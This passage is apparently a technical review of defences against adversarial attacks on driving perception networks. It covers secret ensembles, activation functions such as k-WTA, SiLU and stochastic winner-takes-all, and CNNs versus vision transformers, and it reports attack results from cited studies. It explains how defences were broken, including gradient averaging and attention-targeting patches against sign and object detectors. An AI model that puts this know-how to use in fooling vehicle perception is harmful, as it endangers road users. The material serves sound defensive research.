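A further test added a penalty for disagreement among the surrogates, because AdROD-I uses disagreement to find hidden objects. The penalty weakened the attack, which may be another sign of poor optimisation. The designers conclude instead that hiding the sign and making the detectors agree are conflicting aims, but a patch that hid the sign completely from every detector would achieve both.

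A better test would fix ten surrogates, optimise a patch for much longer from several starting points, and check whether it hides the sign from those same ten. If it does but fails on newly generated detectors, the variety is real and the attacker needs more surrogates. If it fails even on the ten, and more steps and better losses don't help, there may be no patch that fools them all. The attack should also:

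- start from the plain patch in some runs, and keep the best patch found, so that extra knowledge can't make the result worse;
- concentrate on whichever surrogate is still most confident that the sign is there;
- draw new surrogates at each step once it works on a fixed set;
- include smooth patches, which pixel shuffling should disrupt less.

Giving the attacker the actual random numbers would then show how much of the protection depends on keeping them secret. Attackers with this information succeeded 52% of the time against Sardino, but the AdROD paper reports no such test.

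### What a secret ensemble cannot cover

The random numbers must be secret and unpredictable. Someone who can read the car's memory as it drives could obtain the numbers, but Song and colleagues argue that such an intruder would attack the car's software directly instead of printing stickers. A predictable random number generator would be a more serious weakness, because an attacker could reproduce the models without access to the car.

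AdROD protects only against attacks on real objects, such as hiding a sign or changing its label. It does not stop a projected image of a sign from making the car brake, though a convincing projection might fool a person too. The lidar ensemble does address false objects, but attacks that created them were the most successful against it. It was also less effective for smaller road users. Attacks that created a false pedestrian succeeded 50% of the time, down from 85% without the defence, and attacks that hid a real one succeeded 30% of the time, down from 40%.

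AdROD-II also can only detect the loss of an object that it has already detected. If a sign first comes into view around a bend, at a distance where its patch already works, the tracker has no earlier detection to compare against and the ensemble never starts. The designers think it is difficult in practice to suppress detection continuously like this, and suggest running the ensemble periodically as a safeguard. The checks would have to be frequent enough to leave the car room to brake.

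## Can a different activation function make a network robust?

Running several networks on every frame takes computation that a car may not have to spare. Replacing the activation function takes almost none, because the network keeps its size and its layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and the activation function σ turns that sum into the unit's output. For a network with one hidden layer, whose weights are *W* and whose output weights are *v*, the score and its gradient are

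$$f(x) = v \cdot \sigma(Wx), \qquad \nabla f(x) = W^{\top}\left(v \odot \sigma'(Wx)\right)$$

where ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element. The slope σ′ determines how strongly each unit responds to a small change in the image, and it also appears in the gradient that an attacker follows. ReLU's slope is either 0 or 1, so a ReLU network's score consists of linear pieces that meet at creases, where the gradient changes abruptly.

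A designer can use σ to make the network respond less to small changes, which removes adversarial examples, or to make the gradient useless, which only hides them. The two are easy to confuse. The function tanh levels off at 1, and its slope is only 0.0002 when a unit's sum is 5. If an attacker can lower the sum only to 4, the output falls by less than 0.001 and the unit is protected. If the attacker can lower the sum to 0, the output falls from 1 to 0, even though the gradient at the original image is almost zero.

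### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to deny the attacker a gradient. They wanted adversarial examples to be "evasive rather than eliminated". Their function, k-WTA, looks at all the outputs *y* of a layer together, keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest elements of } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

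A fixed share γ of each layer survives. With γ = 0.1, a layer with 10,000 outputs keeps 1,000 of them.

Suppose a layer has four outputs, *k* is 2, and a unit in the next layer has weights (1, 2, −2, 1). An attacker raises the third output from 0.49 to 0.51:

| Layer's outputs | After ReLU | Next unit's sum | After k-WTA | Next unit's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.50, 0.49, −0.2) | (0.9, 0.50, 0.49, 0) | 0.92 | (0.9, 0.50, 0, 0) | 1.90 |
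| (0.9, 0.50, 0.51, −0.2) | (0.9, 0.50, 0.51, 0) | 0.88 | (0.9, 0, 0.51, 0) | −0.12 |

The next unit's sum changes by 0.04 with ReLU but drops by 2.02 with k-WTA, because the third output has replaced the second. The gradient at the original image doesn't reflect this drop, since the third output was zero there and would have stayed zero under a small enough change.

Xiao and colleagues proved that these jumps become denser as a layer gets wider, so a tiny change to the image is very likely to change the set of winners in a wide layer. They knew of no smooth approximation that an attacker could substitute for k-WTA, and argued that any approximation's error would build up from layer to layer until the estimated gradient was useless.

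Training also relies on gradients, but it still works with this function because it changes the weights rather than the images. In a sufficiently wide layer, different training images activate almost entirely separate sets of units, so a small weight update changes the winners for only a few images at a time. The loss summed over the whole training set is therefore fairly smooth. In practice, networks with γ of 0.2 or less trained slowly, so the researchers began with a larger γ and reduced it in small steps.

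They tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031, or about 8/255. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any of their attacks:

| Training | Activation | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | k-WTA, γ = 0.1 | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA, γ = 0.1 | 78.9% | 50.7% |

Xiao and colleagues checked for gradient masking by transferring attacks from a separately trained copy of the network. The transferred attacks were less effective than the white-box attacks. They took this as evidence that the robustness was real.

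### Averaging away the jumps

Tramèr and colleagues included k-WTA in the 2020 paper that also re-examined three ensembles. They gave its claimed accuracy with adversarial training as 50.0%, slightly below the figure in the table. They objected that the transfer test proves little, because even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time and so can rarely disprove a claim of 50% accuracy or less. Xiao and colleagues had tried no attack that queries the network directly, and their gradient attacks had used only 20 to 40 steps and no repeated attempts.

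Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the network's scores along a line leading away from a clean image. As the input changed by no more than 0.1%, the scores stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new level and levelled off again. A gradient gives the slope within one of these plateaus, so it can't guide an attack beyond the plateau's edge.

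Their solution was to average gradients over a wider neighbourhood. At each step, they drew random perturbations δ from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8/255, the same size as the attack limit, and used each one with both signs:

$$g(x) \propto \sum_{i=1}^{M/2} \left[\nabla_x L(f(x+\delta_i),\, y) + \nabla_x L(f(x-\delta_i),\, y)\right], \qquad M = 20{,}000$$

Each gradient reflects a different plateau, so averaging them cancels what is specific to one plateau and leaves the direction they share. After 100 steps in the averaged direction, accuracy was 0% for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The attack requires no new technique, but it needs two million gradients per image. That much computation would be feasible for someone designing a single sticker.

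Adversarial training with ReLU had kept 43.6% accuracy under attack in Xiao and colleagues' tests. Those attacks were weaker, but adversarially trained ReLU networks have stayed robust under much stronger ones, so k-WTA had made adversarial training far less effective. Adversarial training works only if the attack used during training finds adversarial examples. With k-WTA that attack mostly failed, and the network learned to resist perturbations that were already fairly harmless. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in several other defences combined with adversarial training.

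### Functions with a ceiling

Making a network respond less is the more promising aim. ReLU's output grows without limit, so an attacker who can drive a few units very high can swamp the rest. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, tried several bounded functions in Inception v3 on ImageNet, with adversarial training on one-step attacks. ReLU6 is ReLU with a ceiling of 6. ReluDecay rises and then falls again:

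$$\text{ReluDecay}(z) = \frac{r}{1 + 0.1\,r^2}, \qquad r = \max(0, z)$$

Its output peaks at about 1.6 when *z* is 3.2, so stronger inputs produce weaker outputs. Kurakin and colleagues tested the networks with two iterated attacks. One pushes the image towards the class that the network considers least likely, and the other simply raises the loss on the true class. The accuracies were:

| Activation | Clean | Least likely class, 4/255 | True class, 4/255 | Least likely class, 16/255 | True class, 16/255 |
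|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 77.5% | 8.0% | 23.2% | 1.6% | 21.0% |
| ReLU6 | 77.7% | 13.7% | 26.1% | 1.9% | 23.2% |
| ReluDecay | 75.3% | 25.8% | 20.6% | 2.4% | 15.2% |
| tanh | 74.5% | 6.6% | 22.0% | 0.9% | 20.7% |

Kurakin and colleagues concluded that such functions could serve as an additional defence against iterated attacks. At 4/255, ReluDecay kept 25.8% under one attack, compared with 8.0% for ReLU, but it did worse than ReLU under the other. Taking the more damaging attack for each function, ReluDecay's lead shrinks to 20.6% compared with 8.0%. Those attacks took only five steps. At 16/255, where the attacks took twenty steps, no function kept more than 2.4%.

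The tent function, a later bounded activation function, is zero outside a limited range of inputs. *Improved Adversarial Robustness by Reducing Open Space Risk via Tent Activations* (2019) proves that networks using ReLU, sigmoid or tanh can assign an unbounded region, far from any training image, to a known class, but networks using the tent function cannot. The paper also reports the best overall results of the time against six white-box attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But adversarial examples lie very close to ordinary images, so a guarantee about distant regions does not explain why the tent function should stop them. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked included neither the tent function nor Kurakin and colleagues' functions.

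### Functions that the network learns

A network can also learn the shape of its activation function during training. In Tavakoli, Agostinelli and Baldi's *SPLASH* (2020), the function consists of straight segments joined at fixed hinges, and each layer learns its own slopes *a*:

$$h(z) = \sum_{s=1}^{4} \left[a_+^s \max(0,\, z - b^s) + a_-^s \max(0,\, -z - b^s)\right]$$

The hinges *b* are at 0, ±1, ±2 and ±2.5. Training starts with the first positive slope at 1 and all the other slopes at 0, which makes the function a ReLU. By the end, many layers had learned a roughly symmetric V, with positive outputs for both positive and negative inputs. Tavakoli and colleagues suggest that this shape explains the robustness they measured, citing a theoretical argument that symmetric units suppress unusually strong signals. But a V such as |*z*| has a slope of −1 below 0 and 1 above it, so the shape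 alone doesn't make a unit respond less to small changes.

The experiments used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and no adversarial training. In ResNet-20, replacing ReLU with the SPLASH activation function lowered the success rate of FGSM with a perturbation limit of 0.04 from 73.6% to 61.7%, and that of a one-pixel attack from 68.9% to 49.3%. The success rate of the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack fell only from 90.3% to 87.0%. Across four architectures, that attack succeeded 86% to 90% of the time against networks using SPLASH.

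The shrinking advantage suggests that SPLASH mostly hinders weak attacks. The main results do not include PGD, and the designers ran every attack themselves without adapting any to SPLASH. Tramèr and colleagues did not examine SPLASH either. Even if the reported figures are accurate, a competent attacker fools the network on nearly nine images in ten, and training it took 1.2 to 3 times as long.

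### Drawing the winner at random

Stochastic local winner-takes-all (LWTA) combines competition between units with randomness. Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis (2021), in *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness*, divide each layer into small blocks. One unit in each block wins and passes on its weighted sum *h* unchanged, while the others output zero. The winner is drawn at random, with probabilities that favour larger sums:

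$$\Pr(\text{unit } u \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{h_u}}{\sum_v e^{h_v}}$$

If a block of two units has sums of 2 and 1, it outputs (2, 0) with probability 0.73 and (0, 1) with probability 0.27. The same image can therefore activate different units each time it is run through the network.

With adversarial training, the largest network Panousis and colleagues tested reached 92.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 82.6% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The same architecture with ReLU kept 55.8% under ordinary PGD. Averaging 20 gradients at each attack step, to allow for the randomness in their network, lowered its accuracy to 79.0%.

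These scores are too high to accept without a much harder test. They exceed the 75.28% of the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 benchmark, and even the smallest LWTA network, a tenth as wide as the largest, scored 74.7% under AutoAttack. *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021), an earlier paper from the same line of work, plots the network's scores during a PGD attack. They change steadily with ReLU but jump about with LWTA. The paper presents these jumps as a strength and attributes them to the random sampling. However, the plots looked much the same for k-WTA, a defence that later failed.

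Randomness also makes the usual checks less reliable, as Boytsov and colleagues found with their random ensemble. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the robustness of noise-injecting defences often comes mainly from masked gradients. As a counterexample, they built a defence that passes all five common checks for masking but still depends on it.

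No independent adaptive attack on stochastic LWTA appears to have been published. An obvious one would replace each random draw with its average, so that the block in the example outputs (1.46, 0.27), and compute the attack on that smooth copy. Training already uses a smooth approximation of the draw, which would give an attacker a good starting point. Until someone tries this, with many more than 20 draws per step, the 79% is best read as an upper bound, and the true figure may be far lower.

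### Smooth functions help adversarial training

The best-supported benefit comes from giving the attacker better gradients. Adversarial training uses gradients twice, to compute the attack and to update the weights, and ReLU's crease degrades both. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, replaced ReLU with functions whose slope changes gradually. One is parametric softplus:

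$$f(z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(1 + e^{\alpha z}\right), \qquad f'(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha z}}$$

With α = 10, its curve is close to ReLU's. But as *z* goes from −0.1 to 0.1, its slope rises gradually from 0.27 to 0.73, while ReLU's jumps from 0 to 1 at *z* = 0.

To find out where the smoothness mattered, they first kept ReLU for computing the network's outputs and used the smooth slope only when computing gradients. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet against one-step attacks and tested it with 200 steps of PGD at 4/255:

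| Training step that uses the smooth slope | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Computing the attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Updating the weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

All four networks use plain ReLU once trained, so the 3.9-point gain must come from better training. Using softplus to compute the outputs as well raised accuracy under attack to 38.7%. SiLU, which multiplies *z* by the sigmoid of *z*, did best, with 42.3% under attack and 69.7% on clean images. ResNet-152, a ReLU network three times as deep, reached only 39.4% under attack.

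Xie and colleagues also tested the effect of smoothness separately from other differences between the functions. They used ELU, an activation function that is smooth when its parameter is 1 and has a crease at an input of zero otherwise. When they raised the parameter from 1 to 2, sharpening the crease, accuracy under attack fell by 7.9 points. A variant that stays smooth at every setting lost only 0.5 points.

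These results show little sign of gradient masking. The SiLU network's accuracy fell from 48.7% with 5 steps of PGD to 42.7% with 50 and 42.3% with 200, so the attack had nearly converged. Doubling the perturbation limit lowered accuracy by more than 25 points, and at 16/255 the attack succeeded on every image. AutoAttack might lower the ImageNet scores somewhat, but it would have to affect SiLU much more than ReLU to close the nine-point gap between them.

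On CIFAR-10, where Xie and colleagues did use AutoAttack, the gains were much smaller. Softplus beat ReLU by 2.3 points, and GELU, another smooth function, beat it by 0.7. SiLU and ELU did worse than ReLU. Those two also had higher error on the training images, so the problem seems to have been the training itself. Xie and colleagues left the search for better settings to later work.

### Which smooth function is best?

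Later researchers have tried to tune the shape. *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) adds two parameters to SiLU:

$$\text{PSSiLU}(z) = \frac{z\left(\text{sigmoid}(\alpha z) - \beta\right)}{1 - \beta}$$

The parameter α sets how sharply the function bends at zero, and β sets its slope for large negative inputs. With β = 0.3, a large negative input produces a positive output 0.43 times its size, so the function is a lopsided version of the V-shaped function that SPLASH networks learned. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose with β and levelled off at about β = 0.3.

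Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, argue that robustness depends most on how sharply the activation function bends, measured by its largest second derivative. This value is α/4 for parametric softplus and α/2 for SiLU with a scaled sigmoid. They adversarially trained networks with values from 1 to 50 and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255. Accuracy under attack peaked at values between 4 and 10 for two architectures, three training methods and both CIFAR datasets. They suggest that a gentler bend leaves the network too close to linear to fit the data, while a sharper one leads training to solutions where small changes in the weights raise the loss steeply.

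The range may not hold elsewhere. On ImageNet, ordinary SiLU beat softplus with α = 10 by 3.6 points, although by this range it should have done worse, since its largest second derivative is 0.5 and softplus's is 2.5. Yu and colleagues also trained each setting only once, so small differences between neighbouring settings could be due to chance. *RCR-AF* (2025) reports that a function designed to limit the network's complexity did better under AutoAttack than ReLU, GELU and SiLU, but its robustness also depends on adversarial training.

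In December 2025, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each of eleven activation functions and judged ReLU the best overall. With a fixed learning rate, ReLU kept 68.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 49.7% for softplus and 38.9% for SiLU. When the learning rate fell during training, ReLU ranked fifth with 50.7%, behind softplus with 58.9%.

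Dang and colleagues' test was too weak to show whether changing the activation function makes a network robust. They compared the functions using only FGSM, and they added random noise to the test images after the attack, with a standard deviation of 0.1, three times the attack limit. This noise can disrupt the perturbation, and an attacker who knew about it would average over it. In a related experiment, a ReLU network scored 66% on clean images, 52% under FGSM and 77% under PGD. A working PGD attack would not have raised accuracy, so the rankings may reflect how each function interacts with the noise and the training schedule. Xie and colleagues' results are much stronger evidence because they used 200 steps of PGD.

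### Driving networks

None of these results comes from a driving task, and tests of activation functions on traffic sign classifiers are hard to find. *Building Robust Deep Neural Networks for Road Sign Detection* (2017) hardened a classifier of German signs, but with adversarial training and defensive distillation, in which a network learns from another network's output probabilities. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which Dang and colleagues describe, had already broken defensive distillation.

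ImageNet is the closest substitute, since its photographs are larger and more varied than CIFAR's. On that evidence, a manufacturer that already trains its sign classifier adversarially should try a smooth function, because the change adds little computation and might add several points of accuracy under attack. Adversarial training may also reduce clean accuracy less in large networks. Xie and colleagues' largest network, EfficientNet-L1, scored 82.2% on clean images after adversarial training with SiLU and 84.1% after ordinary training, whereas ResNet-50 lost 7.1 points. But a network that size may be too slow for a car.

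A smooth activation function is unlikely to be enough without adversarial training. Recent versions of the YOLOv5 detector already use SiLU, which is smooth, yet Zhu and colleagues' patches cut YOLOv5's mAP by more than half.

Bounded functions might help more against patches than against faint perturbations, because a patch can produce very strong responses in one part of the image. Suppose a classifier's last layer averages a unit's output over a grid of 49 positions, and a patch raises the input to the activation function to 100 at three of them. With ReLU, the patch adds about 6.1 to the average. With ReLU6, it can add at most 0.37. In a deep network the patch would affect more positions than it covers, so the benefit would be smaller. Kurakin and colleagues tested only faint perturbations. Testing this on signs would require retraining the same classifier with each function and optimising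 a new patch against each version.

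## Are some architectures harder to fool than others?

A designer can change which parts of the image affect each unit, as well as what the unit computes. In a convolutional neural network (CNN), such as ResNet, small filters slide across the image, so a unit in an early layer responds only to a small area. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square tiles, often 16 pixels wide, and converts each into a list of numbers called a token. An operation called attention then lets every token take in information from every other token, however far apart they are.

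Many researchers expected attention to make networks harder to fool. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) summarises the arguments. A transformer can use features of the whole image and seems to rely on broad, slowly varying patterns, which faint perturbations disturb less than they disturb fine detail. The first experiments appeared to confirm the expectation, but the networks they compared differed in much more than attention.

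### Transformers and CNNs with matched training

Two early studies that favoured transformers compared ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, with ViT-B, which has about 86 million. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million weights. After 100 epochs of training on ImageNet, the two networks had almost the same clean accuracy, 76.9% for ResNet-50 and 76.8% for DeiT-S.

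When AutoAttack could change each pixel by at most 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step, the transformer's accuracy was 22.1% and the CNN's was 17.8%. At the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255, both fell to 0%, so attention alone gave no useful protection.

Bai and colleagues then trained both networks adversarially with a one-step attack:

| Network | Activation | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
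|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

The transformer led the standard CNN by nine points under AutoAttack, but the lead disappeared once the CNN also used GELU, a smooth activation function. The gain therefore came from GELU rather than attention.

Matching the training across architectures isn't simple, because a recipe that suits one can hurt another. When Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S with the usual CNN recipe, its accuracy under PGD fell by 8.4 points. When they used DeiT-S's own heavy data augmentation (random distortions and mixtures of the training images), adversarial training collapsed, leaving about 4% accuracy under a five-step attack. Introducing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised that to about 44%.

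Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, gave each architecture a better recipe. They compared a small ViT with ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, at similar sizes and computing costs. Starting from an ordinarily trained network, they added heavy augmentation and extended adversarial training from 50 to 300 epochs. They also replaced the step that cuts the image into tiles with a few small convolutional layers, called a convolutional stem. Training used only L∞ attacks, so the L2 results, at a limit of 2, measure resistance to an unfamiliar kind of perturbation:

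| Network with convolutional stem | Clean | L∞ at 4/255 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, basic training | 64.2% | 37.6% | 40.2% |
| ViT-S, basic training | 62.8% | 34.4% | 39.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T, full recipe | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% |
| ViT-S, full recipe | 72.5% | 48.1% | 50.4% |

The better training recipe raised accuracy under L∞ attacks by 12 to 14 points, while the architectures ended up only 1.4 points apart. The transformer did slightly better under L2 attacks. The stem also mattered more than the choice between attention and convolution. With basic training, changing the stem raised ConvNeXt's accuracy under L2 attacks from 28.9% to 40.2%, though it hardly changed the L∞ result.

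Singh and colleagues also tested a network laid out like a ViT but with convolutions in place of attention. This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of attention. With the stem and the full recipe, the network's accuracy under L∞ attacks was 45.9%, 2.2 points lower than the ViT's. But its clean accuracy was also 2.3 points lower, so the ViT may simply be the better classifier.

Larger networks are also closely matched. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compares two adversarially trained networks with just under 200 million weights each. ConvNeXt-L scores 78.8% on clean images and 60.1% under AutoAttack, and the transformer Swin-L scores 79.7% and 62.3%. The gap under attack is 22 of the 1,000 test images. Both AutoAttack scores are far above the 46.7% average of the 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models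 in Bunzel's benchmark.

Reznik and colleagues also tested whether CNNs or transformers classify images more like people do. They generated 1,008 images on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. People agreed with each of the four networks tested, two CNNs and two transformers, between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, so no network's judgement was much closer to theirs than the others were. A further analysis that took confidence into account found a weak match with people for the CNNs only.

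Some researchers still see an advantage for transformers. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reports that three transformers rely more on robust features than most CNNs do, and that the number of weights is unrelated to robustness. Measuring which features a network uses gives weaker evidence than measuring its accuracy under an optimised attack. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Dingeto and Kim that made transformers more robust than CNNs, but this method too changes how the networks are trained.

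The ranking can also depend on the perturbation. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, and an attacker can shift the waves' positions, or phases, instead of changing pixels directly. According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), transformers lose accuracy faster than ResNets under such attacks. For ordinary changes in the data, such as unfamiliar backgrounds, *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) found "no clear winner".

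### Attacking a transformer and a CNN together

A weak attack can make architectures look very different in robustness. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, tested eight CIFAR-10 networks, none of them adversarially trained, with perturbations limited to 0.031. Under FGSM, accuracy was 23.0% for ResNet-56, 56.3% for the transformer ViT-L-16 and 85.2% for a large CNN called BiT. Under the stronger PGD attack, the same three networks fell to 0%, 1.2% and 0%. A version of PGD with an adaptive step size reduced all eight networks to 0%.

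The more useful difference is that attacks transfer poorly between transformers and CNNs. On ImageNet, 86.7% of the adversarial examples made for ResNet-50 also fooled ResNet-152, a larger CNN. But only 26.3% of those made for ViT-L-16, a transformer, fooled a large BiT CNN, and only 13.5% transferred the other way.

Mahmood and colleagues therefore built an ensemble that picks either ViT-L-16 or BiT at random for each image. An attack on the transformer alone would succeed whenever the system picked the transformer and 26.3% of the time when it picked BiT, or about 63% overall. That suggests a robust accuracy of 37%, but an attacker who knows both networks can optimise against both. Mahmood and colleagues did this with the following combination of gradients:

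$$G = \sum_{k} \alpha_k \nabla L_k + \sum_{v} \alpha_v\, \phi_v \odot \nabla L_v$$

The first sum covers the CNNs and the second covers the transformers. The attacker chooses the weights α to balance the networks, and φ is a map of the transformer's attention. At each step, the attack moves every pixel in the direction given by the sign of *G*. It succeeded 74.0% of the time on CIFAR-10, 84.4% on CIFAR-100 and 91.8% on ImageNet. Poor transfer had shown only that a perturbation made for one network rarely fools the other.

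The mixed ensemble did better against attackers without the weights. When Mahmood and colleagues let one attack make 10,000 queries per image, the ensemble's accuracy was 32 to 73 percentage points higher than a single network's. The random choice of network may account for part of this gain, because Boytsov and colleagues found that such randomness can disrupt query-based attacks.

A test with a substitute model is more convincing. The attacker trained a transformer on the ensemble's labels for the whole CIFAR-10 training set, then attacked that transformer. The ensemble kept 57% accuracy, about 26 points more than a single network. Pairing a transformer with a CNN may therefore be worthwhile for a manufacturer that keeps its weights secret and already runs two networks. But the attacker trained only one substitute, and training both a transformer and a CNN would be an obvious improvement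 to the attack.

### Why patches are a particular problem for attention

Training data explains why transformers at first seemed much better at resisting patches. Bai and colleagues attacked ordinarily trained networks with up to four textured patches covering at most 10% of the image. The transformer DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy, while ResNet-50 kept only 19.7%. They suspected that the difference came from the training data, because DeiT-S had been trained with CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another. ResNet-50 trained with CutMix kept 49.1%, and adding a second kind of augmentation raised this to 52.4%.

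That attack did not exploit the way attention works. Each token *i* has a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*, all computed from its content. Attention compares the token's query with every key and takes a weighted average of the values:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where *d* is the length of the queries and keys. Suppose a token has scores of 2, 1 and 0 with three keys. The weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a patch changes the third key so that its score rises to 7, the weights become 0.007, 0.002 and 0.991. The output now comes almost entirely from the patch, even though the other two parts of the image haven't changed. If the same key scores highly with every query, the patch can dominate the whole layer.

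Lovisotto and colleagues showed that ordinary gradient attacks tend to miss this weakness. When one attention score is 10 below another, its softmax weight is at most about 0.00005 and barely responds to a small change in the score. In the transformers they examined, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about a twentieth of the gradient through the values. PGD therefore works mainly through the values and treats the weights as almost fixed. This is a mild form of gradient masking caused by softmax, a standard component of transformers, rather than by a deliberate defence.

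Their attack, Attention-Fool, raises the scores *s* directly, before the exponential flattens the gradient. Patches covering 0.5% of the image reduced a ViT's accuracy on ImageNet to as low as 0%. In a 224×224 image, that is the area of one 16×16 tile, or one token in 196. The attack also reduced the mAP of DETR, an attention-based object detector, to below 3% on COCO photographs. Ordinary training seems to worsen this weakness. In the first layer of a ViT-B, the largest factor by which the query and key weights can amplify their input was 0.8 at random initialisation and 61 after training.

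These were white-box attacks that inserted patches digitally at a fixed position, so a printed patch on a road would be less reliable. They still show that Bai and colleagues' patch results probably overstate how robust DeiT-S is. A fair comparison would adapt the attack to each architecture.

### Detectors and segmentation networks

A detector or segmentation network usually consists of a backbone, which extracts features from the image, and further layers that turn those features into boxes or pixel labels. The DETR result shows that attention in a detector can let a small patch influence the whole scene. Zhu and colleagues showed with their patches that convolutional detectors are vulnerable too. But the three detectors they attacked differ in backbone, training and clean accuracy, so the results don't show how much the backbone matters.

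Segmentation designs that perform differently on clean images can still all fail under attack. Pavlitska, Eisen and Zöllner tested two designs whose mIoU differed by about 11 points on clean road scenes, and PGD reduced both to 1% or less. Both were trained on the same images, without adversarial training.

If the ImageNet results carry over to driving perception, adversarially training the backbone should improve robustness much more than replacing convolutions with attention. But an attack on a detector can also target the layers outside the backbone that predict bounding boxes.

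### Sign classifiers

Much of the research on traffic signs has tested the same few small networks. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, asked whether the results hold for other networks. They compared three networks designed for signs with five general-purpose ones, all of them CNNs, on German signs from GTSRB and American signs from the LISA dataset. Every network had the same training settings, and clean accuracy on LISA ranged only from 99.3% to 99.9%, but the networks varied in size from 0.7 to 16.5 million weights.

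The researchers optimised two kinds of pattern to make each network give a particular wrong label, such as a 45 mph limit for a stop sign. One kind was inconspicuous, resembling dirt or graffiti, and the other was more visible. On an American stop sign, the visible pattern produced the intended label with 99.99% confidence on CNN-STN, one of the networks designed for signs, and with about 90% on the general-purpose DenseNet and ResNet18. MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 resisted both patterns.

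Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that the standard sign networks are much easier to fool than general-purpose ones. This is a good reason to test new attacks on more networks, but weak evidence that MobileNetV2 or ShuffleNetV2 is robust. The attack settings were the same for every network, so a network may have resisted only because the settings didn't suit it. The digital tests covered only two signs from each dataset.

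For the three sign networks, the researchers printed the altered stop signs and moved a camera towards them. The attack success rates were:

| Network | Trained on LISA, inconspicuous | Trained on LISA, visible | Trained on GTSRB, inconspicuous | Trained on GTSRB, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 100% | 100% | 1.7% | 39.1% |
| Large CNN | 52.0% | 61.0% | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| CNN-STN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

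CNN-STN resisted the visible pattern completely when trained on American signs but failed completely when trained on German ones, so changing the training data could matter as much as changing the network. The pattern that fooled the American version digitally, with 99.99% confidence, was so faint that the sign looked almost normal, and it had no effect once printed.

### Steering networks with and without attention

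Some driving systems predict the steering angle directly from camera images. Nadella, Barua and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness of Steering Angle Prediction with Attention Mechanism*, added attention to two ResNets that do this. A side branch of the network produces a mask that strengthens the features in some parts of the image and weakens them in others, which differs from how attention works in a transformer.

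The networks being compared had similar sizes and the same training data, and their clean errors differed by less than 7%. This separates the effect of attention better than most driving studies do. The table gives the mean squared error, with angles in radians:

| Network and attack | Without attention | With attention | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32, FGSM, ε = 3 | 0.336 | 0.291 | 13% |
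| ResNet32, PGD, ε = 0.01 | 4.763 | 2.581 | 46% |
| ResNet32, PGD, ε = 3 | 5.853 | 2.695 | 54% |
| ResNet26, FGSM, ε = 0.7 | 0.574 | 0.252 | 56% |
| ResNet26, PGD, ε = 0.7 | 9.636 | 5.616 | 42% |

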